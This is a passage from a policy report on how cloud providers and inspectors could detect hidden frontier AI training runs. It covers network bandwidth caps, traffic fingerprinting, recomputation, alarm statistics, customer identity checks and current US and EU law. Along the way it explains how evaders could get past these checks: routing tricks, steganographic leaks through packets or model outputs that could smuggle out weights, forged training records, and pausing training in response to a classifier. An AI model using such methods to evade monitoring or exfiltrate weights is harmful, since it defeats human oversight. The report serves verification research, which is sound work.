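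A cloud provider, though, would have difficulty deciding which computation to exclude. A company that serves a popular chatbot may use more computation on its users than on its next model. The provider would have to separate inference for users from inference for training, which is harder than separating inference from parameter updates. It would also have to exclude experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that development work, including failed runs, used 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, again excluding synthetic data. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs account for only 10 to 23% of research and development spending on computation at three major AI companies. A provider that counted all research and development computation towards one model could overestimate that model's training by a factor of four to ten.

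The other option is to regulate models by what they can do, using a capability test that would treat distilled and pre-trained models alike. Computation is only a loose guide to capability, especially after reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction-following and by 5 or 6 points on tests of complex reasoning. Yet all the post-training specific to the larger reasoning model took only about 8% of that model's GPU-hours.

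But a provider can't measure capabilities from power draw or telemetry. Someone has to test the model itself, which requires knowing that it exists and having access to it. A developer that hides a training run is unlikely to disclose the resulting model, so regulators would still need leads from providers. Those leads could include unusually large bills, a cluster that appears to be updating a model, or inference servers that keep receiving new parameters.

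## Can network limits and recomputation do what classification cannot?

Every method so far involves inferring what chips are doing from the traces they leave. Instead, a provider or inspector could cap the traffic between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but many groups can't train a large model together. They could also keep a record of the work and rerun a random sample of it on trusted machines.

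Most research on network limits and recomputation is aimed at enforcing treaties, where the suspect is the data centre's operator. This affects how useful the two methods are in a commercial cloud, because a treaty can forbid things that cloud customers take for granted.

### Room for text but not for gradients

The text going in and out of a chatbot takes up very little bandwidth. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compared it with the training traffic for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a hypothetical data centre divided into pods of 128 H100s with fast connections inside each pod. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes of gradients a second. A pod serving users would take in about 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 kilobytes, which is 1.5 million times less.

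Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart allowed for updates 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which reduces training traffic to about 13 megabytes (MB) a second. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes a second, which would accommodate inference but make even low-communication training run about 100 times slower.

A cap that tight would also hinder legitimate work. Loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need a faster connection from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours. An evader could use those windows to exchange updates, but the pods would have to train separately for nearly 28,000 steps in between, and the experiments described earlier tested no more than 500. Images and video may not fit under the cap. Scher and Thiergart present their numbers only as an illustration. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed pod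 size, the cap, and how to replace a broken chip securely as open questions.

### A looser cap with random routing

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more detailed design. The company is developing that design, so the paper isn't an independent assessment of it.

Each pod is one NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs. Lucid Computing assumes that a current frontier model has about six trillion parameters and that one rack is enough to serve it. Traffic in each direction can't exceed 1 gigabit (125 MB) a second, averaged over a minute. This cap is about 1,800 times as high per chip as the one in the earlier proposal, because newer chips process far more text and the new cap leaves room for images.

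A router sends each user request to a random pod, and pods can't contact one another directly. This is meant to stop an operator from splitting a model across pods and passing intermediate results between them.

Lucid Computing estimates that these restrictions would slow the training of a model ten times the size of the current frontier by a factor of at least 350. Such a model would have 60 trillion parameters. Even at a frugal 8 bytes per parameter, training it takes 480 TB of memory, and a rack has 30.5 TB of fast memory. The operator would therefore have to divide each copy of the model into 16 stages, each on its own rack. For every token, intermediate results have to cross 15 boundaries between stages in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass. Only one rack in 16 holds the stage that comes next, so a randomly routed message takes 16 attempts on average to reach one. The slowdown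 is

I = T · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · β)

T is the number of tokens a rack could process each second without the restrictions (12,000), and S is the number of stages (16). b is the amount of data sent per token across each boundary, about 8 kilobytes after compression. f is the share of racks that hold the right stage (1/16), and β is the cap of 125 MB a second. The result is about 370 tokens a second. At that pace, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs, four years. Seferis and Fist treat anything over three years as effectively safe.

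### How solid is the estimate?

Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis behind this figure. Nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it, but Lucid Computing is working on a prototype for adversarial testing.

Many of the assumptions favour the evader, such as perfect overlap between computing and communication and no hardware failures. The analysis also assumes the evader can compress the intermediate results fourfold, which researchers have shown only when fine-tuning much smaller models. If eightfold compression worked and the model had unusually narrow layers, the slowdown would fall to a factor of about 140. Training on the 10,000 racks would then take about 18 months, the longest Seferis and Fist think a developer would accept.

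The estimate also assumes that the operator can't choose which racks sit behind which router. If it could, it would put all the racks that hold one stage behind the same router. Every message would then reach a rack that could use it, and the slowdown could be as low as 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

The slowdown also depends on the size of the new model. With the same layer width and compression, the formula gives a slowdown of only about 75 for a model twice the size of the current frontier. The analysis also seems to overstate how fast the racks could train without restrictions. Its 12,000 tokens a second implies a peak speed that NVIDIA quotes for matrices in which half the values are zero, which is twice the peak for ordinary training. Correcting this would halve the two slowdowns, to about 185 and 37.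 But the 60-trillion-parameter run would still take four years, because the network limits its speed.

The biggest gap is for models that fit on one rack. Training the trillion-parameter model from the section on splitting takes about 16 TB of memory, so each rack could hold a full copy and wouldn't have to pass intermediate results to other racks. Random routing would hardly matter either, because every rack would need the same update. With the exchange method in that section that sent the least data, each copy sent about 5.5 MB a second, less than a twentieth of the cap.

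Lucid Computing doesn't claim to prevent training within a single pod, but it expects the cap and the router to stop such runs from spreading efficiently across many pods. Judging from these figures, such runs could probably still spread efficiently if low-communication training works at that scale. The tighter cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed would slow the same run about 44-fold.

The looser cap also allows reinforcement learning. After each training step, Cursor's generating clusters downloaded a few gigabytes of changed parameters, which would take less than a minute under this cap.

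### Recording everything that goes in and out

A bandwidth cap limits how much data can move but doesn't reveal what the data are for. The taps mentioned earlier hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, which keeps a record for later checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to do this between two parties that distrust each other.

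Much of the design deals with hidden messages. An operator could hide information in unused parts of a network packet's header or in the exact timing of packets, so the gateway overwrites the header fields that could hide a message and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It sends the inspector only hashes, and a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of that signal to confirm that no secrets are leaking. The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips.

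A model's answers can still carry hidden messages, because the operator can influence which words the model picks. Even if an inspector re-ran the answers, small rounding differences would let the operator hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that no other connection leads out of the building, and nobody has built such a gateway yet.

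Taps closer to the chips would record more of the work. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, installing them would require redesigning the hardware, because individual chips exchange terabytes a second over links that are often proprietary or packaged with the chip. Tapping the links between servers is easier, but a tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples.

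### Running a sample again

Hashes become useful when someone checks the work behind them, and a draft system design by Cankaya describes one way to do this. The inspector picks some of the recorded hashes at random. The operator must then put the corresponding data into a sealed computing facility inside the data centre. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the operator fails the check. Otherwise, at least three separate sets of computers repeat the calculation, one each from the operator, the inspector and a third party. A verdict leaves the facility only if they all agree.

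The fast processors that repeat the calculation can come from an untrusted supplier. A small secure device gives them the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed output, so a compromised processor can't copy it.

The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. If a share p of the recorded work is false and the inspector checks n random pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

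1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3,000 checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator who misreports one piece of work in a thousand. If the operator misreported a tenth of its work, 29 checks would give the same chance.

These odds apply only to work that the taps recorded. A hidden job that sends nothing across the boundary never enters the sample, so the inspector also needs evidence that the chips had no spare capacity. Cankaya suggests using memory tests like those of Monfared and colleagues and comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done.

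Recomputation could help detect reinforcement learning, which classifiers tend to mistake for ordinary inference. The inspector can recompute an answer only with the exact parameters that produced it. If a server kept loading new parameters, the inspector would see this in the records, even though every answer was genuine inference.

### Why the same calculation gives different answers

GPUs often fail to reproduce their own results exactly, because they round as they add and don't always add in the same order. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

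A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of numbers, and the order depends on the type of GPU, the software, how the chips divide up the language model, and how many requests they process together. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. That difference can occasionally change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

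An inspector can tolerate small differences and test statistically whether the declared model is likely to have produced the text. This is practical, but the operator can still hide messages in the way described above. Alternatively, the operator can use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrive. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

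Cankaya would let operators keep most of their existing software, as long as they log everything that affects the order of additions. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the log can be short. The inspector can then repeat the calculation on the same kind of GPU, or imitate that GPU's order of additions on another processor. Cankaya has demonstrated this imitation on a 4-billion-parameter model, but hasn't yet made the software efficient.

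### Can inspectors re-run training?

For a declared training run, the developer saves the model at intervals. The inspector picks two successive saved versions at random and repeats the training between them. Repeating even one step for a trillion-parameter model would take about 200 H100s in a facility that both sides trust.

A match doesn't prove the training was real. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could join records from different runs, or write "training" code that copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. Inspectors can make these forgeries much harder by requiring random starting parameters and a random order for the training data. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences, and a random data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it learns.

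### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which should be able to establish compliance without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- network taps
- external sensors, such as power meters, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

In the third layer, recomputation confirms that the declared work is real, and the sensors help show whether the chips did anything else. Neither workload classification nor bandwidth caps are among the layers. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of development or deployment.

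Baker and colleagues don't say when the layers will be ready. They think the three that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that bandwidth caps would take less than two years to develop and partial recomputation one to five. Lucid Computing calls its design rapidly deployable because it uses standard network equipment, but two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, the design has not been built.

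### What would cloud customers accept?

Lucid Computing wants each pod to become a "pure inference appliance", in which the model can't search the web, run code or fetch files. To use a tool, the model sends a request to software outside the pod, which runs the tool and submits the result as a new request. The router will usually send that new request to a different pod.

That pod has to read the whole conversation again. If an AI agent makes 100 tool calls while its conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the pods read about five million tokens in total, 50 times as many as one pod would if it kept the conversation in memory. Lucid Computing accepts that random routing could affect performance and says this needs more research.

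Lucid Computing points out that the design would be much more disruptive for customers who fine-tune models, install their own software or read directly from a database. Those are ordinary reasons to rent GPUs, so a provider couldn't impose these restrictions on its whole cloud. It could impose them on racks that only serve finished models, and perhaps rent those racks more cheaply to customers who need nothing else. If the customer is the suspect, the provider can also choose which racks to put behind each router, and this removes one of the main weaknesses in the estimate.

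A cap without the other restrictions would burden customers less, but it wouldn't stop a well-designed split run. The daily backups described in the section on splitting would fit under Lucid Computing's proposed cap, but they need about 185 times as much bandwidth as Scher and Thiergart's cap allows. Compressed updates need less bandwidth than the backups, so any cap that allows the backups also allows the updates.

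Recomputation requires more from customers. Under a treaty, the operator stores the data that inspectors may ask for, but a cloud customer often holds the only readable copy of its code and data. The customer would therefore have to keep detailed logs and submit samples to a facility it trusted. Most customers would probably refuse, and most rent too little hardware for recomputation to be worthwhile. A provider might reasonably require it of the few that rent tens of thousands of chips, particularly for training runs, since developers already save versions of the model during training.

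The complete system, with guarded buildings and taps on every outside connection, suits only facilities that operate under an agreement. If the agreement also limits those facilities to text inference with a few declared models, they can use a much tighter network cap than a commercial cloud could, and inspectors have far fewer kinds of work to reproduce.

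## Could a provider act on the alarms, and does any law require it to?

A cloud company with 100,000 GPUs that checked each one every 30 seconds would classify 288 million windows a day. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of the windows that contain no training. The company would get about 8.8 million false alarms a day even if none of its customers were training anything. At ten minutes per alarm, it would need more than 180,000 investigators.

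The company has to combine results from many windows before it acts on any of them, because a better classifier alone would still produce too many false alarms. Even one that wrongly flagged only one window in 10,000 would produce almost 29,000 a day.

### Combining windows

Suppose the classifier catches 43% of windows from a disguised job, the figure for the hardest disguise in the telemetry study. If its errors are independent, its chance of catching at least one window in ten is

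1 − (1 − 0.43)^10 ≈ 99.6%.

But a permitted job also gets ten chances to set off an alarm. If one flagged window is enough, the false-alarm rate rises from 3% to

1 − (1 − 0.0306)^10 ≈ 27%,

and the company would suspect about a quarter of its GPUs every five minutes.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several suspicious windows. If the company requires three out of ten, it detects 88% of the disguised training and wrongly flags 0.3% of the permitted work, which still produces about 84,000 false alarms a day across the whole fleet. But after an hour, a permitted job would have about four flagged windows out of 120 and a disguised one about 52, so a cut-off of 30 would almost never misclassify either.

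A sequential test checks whether to raise an alarm after each window, instead of fixing the number of windows in advance. In the standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the monitor starts with a score of one. After each window, it multiplies the score by how many times more likely that result is under hidden training than under permitted work. A flagged window multiplies the score by 0.43 / 0.0306 ≈ 14, and an unflagged one by 0.57 / 0.9694 ≈ 0.59. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes, say, 1,000.

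Disguised training would typically reach that score in four or five minutes. A permitted job would have at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching it, so 100,000 GPUs would produce at most about 100 false alarms, instead of millions a day. The running test that Kimpson and colleagues used with their power meter works similarly.

### Why the errors don't average out

These calculations are too optimistic, because a job tends to keep doing the same thing. As the first section explained, watching for longer helps only if the classifier's misses are scattered. False alarms also tend to repeat, since an image-processing program that looks like training at noon will probably still look like training at one o'clock.

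Longer windows barely improved the telemetry classifier's accuracy, which suggests that its errors on the same job are strongly correlated. Its 30-second windows also started every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information related measurements contain. If the correlation between any two windows from a job is ρ, the average of n windows is only as informative as

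n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, a whole day of 2,880 windows is worth a little more than three.

Sequential tests can fail badly when errors are correlated, because they count each repeat of the same mistake as new evidence. Three flagged windows in a row multiply the score by about 2,800, so a permitted job that the classifier consistently misclassifies would set off the alarm within 90 seconds.

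An evader can also deliberately make missed detections correlated. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's white-box strategies, the evader used a copy of the classifier to decide when to pause training. Monitoring such an evader for longer gives it more chances to adjust.

The provider can still use both methods if it sets the alarm level by counting jobs instead of windows. It would run the monitor on months of work it knows is permitted and measure how many customers set off an alarm at least once. That takes far more data than a laboratory study collects, and the provider would have to repeat the measurement as its customers' work changed.

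### From 100,000 chips to a few customers

The workload is also more manageable because errors cluster, so most of the alarms will come from a small number of jobs. Suppose the company's 100,000 GPUs run 200 jobs of 500 GPUs each, and the classifier persistently misclassifies 3% of the jobs. Nearly all the false alarms then come from six jobs, which one employee can investigate.

Billing records narrow the search further. The example run in the first section used 32,000 H100s, and at most three customers can rent that many at once from a fleet of 100,000. A provider looking only for an undivided frontier run can ignore alarms about everyone else. If the run were split into jobs of 160 chips, as in the earlier example, up to 625 customers could be renting enough chips to run one of those jobs, and the classifier might persistently misclassify about 19 of those customers.

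Correct alarms also pose a difficulty for the provider. Many cloud customers train models lawfully, so most alarms in a commercial cloud will probably identify real but harmless training runs. A provider that correctly identifies a large run still doesn't know whether the developer has reported it. Only the regulator knows that, so the provider and regulator would have to compare records before anyone could call the run hidden.

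### What to do after an alarm

A provider's least drastic response to an alarm is to ask the customer about it. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest warnings when a customer's total computation reaches 50% and 80% of the legal threshold. The example run reaches those points on days 45 and 72. A provider that didn't know how efficiently the customer was using the chips, and so assumed they ran at peak speed, would send the warnings on days 18 and 29.

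Heim and Egan would require a full identity check when the customer reaches the threshold, and the provider would cut off anyone who hadn't completed one. These warnings depend on the amount of computation, not on a classifier, so a company running a busy chatbot would get them too. The classifier's result would help the provider decide how closely to question the customer's answer.

The provider can easily check some answers. A customer who claims to be serving a chatbot should be sending data to many different internet addresses, with less traffic at night when its users are asleep. Heim and Egan list both among the signs that distinguish inference from training. A customer could fake this traffic, so the provider has reason to check further with the rack meters, current probes or recomputation described in earlier sections. Asking questions also warns a dishonest customer that the provider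 is suspicious, so the provider may want to save its recent readings first.

A provider can then suspend the service. Egan and Heim see this as a major advantage of controlling access through the cloud, because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has been sold. Developers regularly save their models, so they can resume a suspended training run later, but the interruption is still expensive. At the $5 per GPU-hour that they assumed in 2023, stopping 32,000 H100s costs about $3.8 million a day in rent alone. If the alarm was false and the cluster was serving a popular product, the customer's users would notice the outage within seconds.

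Suspension is therefore a poor first response to a statistical score. It would be sensible for the provider to check the customer's order and bill first, then question the customer, then take more intrusive measurements, and suspend the service only if the customer refused to cooperate or the evidence contradicted the customer's account. A government could add exceptions for emergencies. Egan and Heim propose that regulators should be able to order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who breaks the rules.

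Reporting a customer is harder to reverse than suspending one, because the provider can't take back what it has told the government. Egan and Heim would require reports only on customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include unclear sources of funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for far more computation than the best current models need.

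Without a legal duty to look for hidden training runs, a provider has commercial reasons not to. Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $350 million in the cloud. A provider may lose a contract of that size if it wrongly accuses the customer, but it still gets paid in full if it overlooks a hidden run.

Experience in banking suggests that a legal duty isn't enough either. Egan and Heim report that US banks largely ignored their reporting obligations for more than a decade because regulators didn't enforce them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, banks filed many more reports, and customers became more evasive.

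### Privacy and trade secrets

The readings that set off an alarm reveal fairly little about the customer. Rahman and Tajdari consider this important in a shared cloud, where more intrusive monitoring would meet legal and ethical objections. Following up on an alarm reveals more, because an honest customer may have to explain what it is building. Even the fact that a company is three weeks into a very large run is valuable to competitors.

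Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop AI models, so they compete with some of their own customers. Such a customer has reason to worry about which employees would see its answers to the provider's questions. A provider could keep its investigators separate from its AI developers, or have an outside auditor question the customer and tell the provider only whether the explanation was satisfactory.

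Egan and Heim note that confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts generally stop providers from examining what customers are doing. They recommend relying on what the provider already knows, such as chip-hours and how the order connects the chips. They expect the industry to react strongly to anything that goes much further, and compare that reaction to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

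That information can't show for certain what a customer is doing, so a government that wants a firm answer will probably have to accept more intrusive checks on the few largest customers. It should specify by law who may see the results of those checks.

### Catching cryptocurrency miners

Covert cryptocurrency mining raises a similar problem that researchers have studied for longer. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used processors' performance counters to recognise mining. Gangwal's team expected that miners could escape detection by limiting how hard they worked the machine, but would earn less.

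This trade-off restrains miners more than it would restrain a developer. A miner's income depends directly on the number of calculations, so giving up half of them to stay hidden halves the income. A developer who takes twice as long still gets the model, and may value it far more than the time lost. The cloud provider also has more financial reason to stop miners. They often use hijacked accounts or free trials, so shutting them down protects its revenue, while shutting down a hidden frontier run could lose it one of its best customers.

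### Who is the customer?

Identity checks avoid many of these technical problems, because a provider can refuse a customer before any chips start running. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and details of everyone who ultimately controls the company, then check these against government registers and sanctions lists. Providers would also record what the customer planned to do and watch for use that didn't match. A workload classifier could help here by detecting signs of training from a customer who had said it would only run a finished model.

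The cost of checking customers should be modest compared with banking, where US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Banks have to check every customer, while a compute threshold set at the frontier would apply to only a handful. Orders large enough to cross it normally take weeks to negotiate anyway. In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, even a request for more than about 512 AI chips usually meant talking to the provider's sales staff.

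Shell companies are the obvious weak point. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim adopt, a company's beneficial owners are the people who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would reach the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out which of them exercised substantial control. Egan and Heim hoped that a national register of owners, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

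Few customers need frontier-scale computing, so Egan and Heim suggest that the government could investigate some of them itself. They also propose that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies which names they have in common and nothing else. This would reveal a customer approaching the threshold at both companies if it used the same name at each.

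Resellers are harder to deal with. A company may rent thousands of chips and rent them out to others, so the original provider knows only the reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate resellers "where relevant". But a reseller has little reason to share its customer list with a larger competitor, and its customers may have resold part of their capacity too. A classifier has an advantage here because it measures what the chips are doing, however many companies are between the provider and the user.

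### Renting chips abroad

Governments have worried most about who uses rented chips when dealing with export controls. In 2023, US rules restricted sales of advanced chips but not remote use of them. Heim and Egan advised against a general ban on remote use by Chinese companies because they feared a ban would push customers to providers outside American influence. They preferred to keep track of Chinese customers and restrict the dangerous ones.

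A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore was therefore not necessarily breaking any rule. The best-known recent case, which is more serious than renting, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in 2023. It became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), published by Free Malaysia Today. Bloomberg also found that two Chinese firms had installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder.

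At the FBI's request, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary to trace its NVIDIA chips. They found server racks with no GPUs in them, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). Malaysia and Singapore have stepped up their own investigations.

Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports. NVIDIA's chief executive told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware of any diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed. DayOne, a large data-centre company, cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the US government put it on a trade blacklist, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

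A workload classifier could not have helped here, because the rack was empty. If chips have left the building, the provider itself is under suspicion, and an inspector has to locate the hardware before checking what it is running. DayOne was responding to an official list with legal consequences, and its decision suggests that such a list can move a company to act quickly. Acting on that list is much easier to justify to a customer than acting on a score from a random forest.

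### What the law asks of cloud providers

The table lists the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Duty on cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce proposal on cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never made final | Would require identity checks and reports on foreign customers' large training runs |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed for chips that serve certain foreign companies above a size limit |
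| Cloud Security Act | Bill introduced in June 2026 | Would allow reports of suspected misuse but not require them |
| EU AI Act | In force | None to detect training; duties fall on the developer |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | None to detect training; duties fall on the developer |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Before Congress | None apparent; aimed at developers |

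None of the measures in force requires a cloud provider to find out whether a customer is training a frontier model.

A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have come closest to requiring providers to act. A 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services had told the department to make providers verify their customers' identities, and Executive Order 14110 extended that mandate to cover large AI models. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run an identification programme and report any foreign customer who could use their services to train a large AI model. Violations would have carried civil and criminal penalties, but the rule wouldn't have covered American customers.

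i2Coalition (2024), an internet industry group, objected strongly in comments to the department, arguing that the proposal gave no "workable standard" for deciding which transactions to report. The complaint is fair, given the evidence in the earlier sections. Billing records show which customers could train a large model, but a provider would need a working classifier to report only those who are doing so.

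Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule. In June 2026, two members of Congress were still proposing a channel for providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, in a bill called the Cloud Security Act (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

### The new rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach in November 2026, with a new rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains how the rule works in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

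Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies worldwide and also covers data centres that start serving such companies after they have the chips. Data centres that were serving them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they could face restrictions on future exports.

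"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for roughly 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is far below frontier scale and less than a fortieth of the American threshold.

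The limit applies to capacity, whether the customer is training a model, serving one or doing something else. This suits current technology, since a data centre can comply without classifying workloads. It needs to know who ultimately owns its customers and add up the chips those customers rent, so identity checks matter far more than telemetry.

The rule also has the weaknesses of identity checks, because a Chinese company that hides behind a shell company in another country looks like a lawful customer. The rule does cover some splitting between sites, since data centres that are networked to work as a single unit count together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether this applies to them, and to consider whether to separate the machines that serve these customers from the rest. How closely sites must be linked to count together will matter a great deal if low-communication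 training spreads, because a single training run can then use sites that exchange very little data.

BIS also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Companies were already under some pressure to check before the rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), published nine months earlier, described data centres as on the front lines of national security law and said regulators expected them to investigate risks in exchange for access to controlled technology.

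The new rule removed an older warning that did concern training. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if they were helping certain foreign customers train a model whose parameters were export-controlled. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. In November 2026 BIS abolished most of that rule, including the category of controlled model parameters on which the red flag depended.

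### Laws aimed at developers

In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the cloud company that rents out the chips. A developer whose model meets the 10^25 threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce the risks. The cloud company has no corresponding duty to detect the training run.

The American state laws also regulate developers. After a controversial California bill called SB 1047, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency, requiring large developers to publish their safety procedures (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud companies, to identify their customers, assess whether those customers intended to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down their work. The governor vetoed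 the bill in September 2024, and the law California passed a year later left out these requirements.

A regulator can still enforce a reporting duty on developers, since a developer whose hidden run is discovered has broken the law and may face penalties. But such laws rely on developers to report themselves, and they don't require a provider that notices a hidden run to report it.

### What Congress is considering

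*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would go much further in regulating developers. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Members of both parties introduced the original version in July 2026, but the Republican who co-led it hasn't formally joined the revised one. The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use.

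Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on cloud companies in any of the three. Yet stricter rules would give developers more reason to hide a training run, which would make an independent check more valuable. Evaluators inside a company can question staff and examine models, but they may not know about chips rented under another name. A developer that has to get approval before release could keep a hidden model for its own use.

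A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. A new company with rich backers and no sales could train a frontier model and not be covered, unless the law also counted its owners' revenue.

The SAFE AI Act could eventually involve cloud providers, because it would let the government require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the easiest of those inputs to measure, and a provider's billing records are the best evidence of it that the developer doesn't control. The regulator would still have the problems with counting computation described in earlier sections. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in early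 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.
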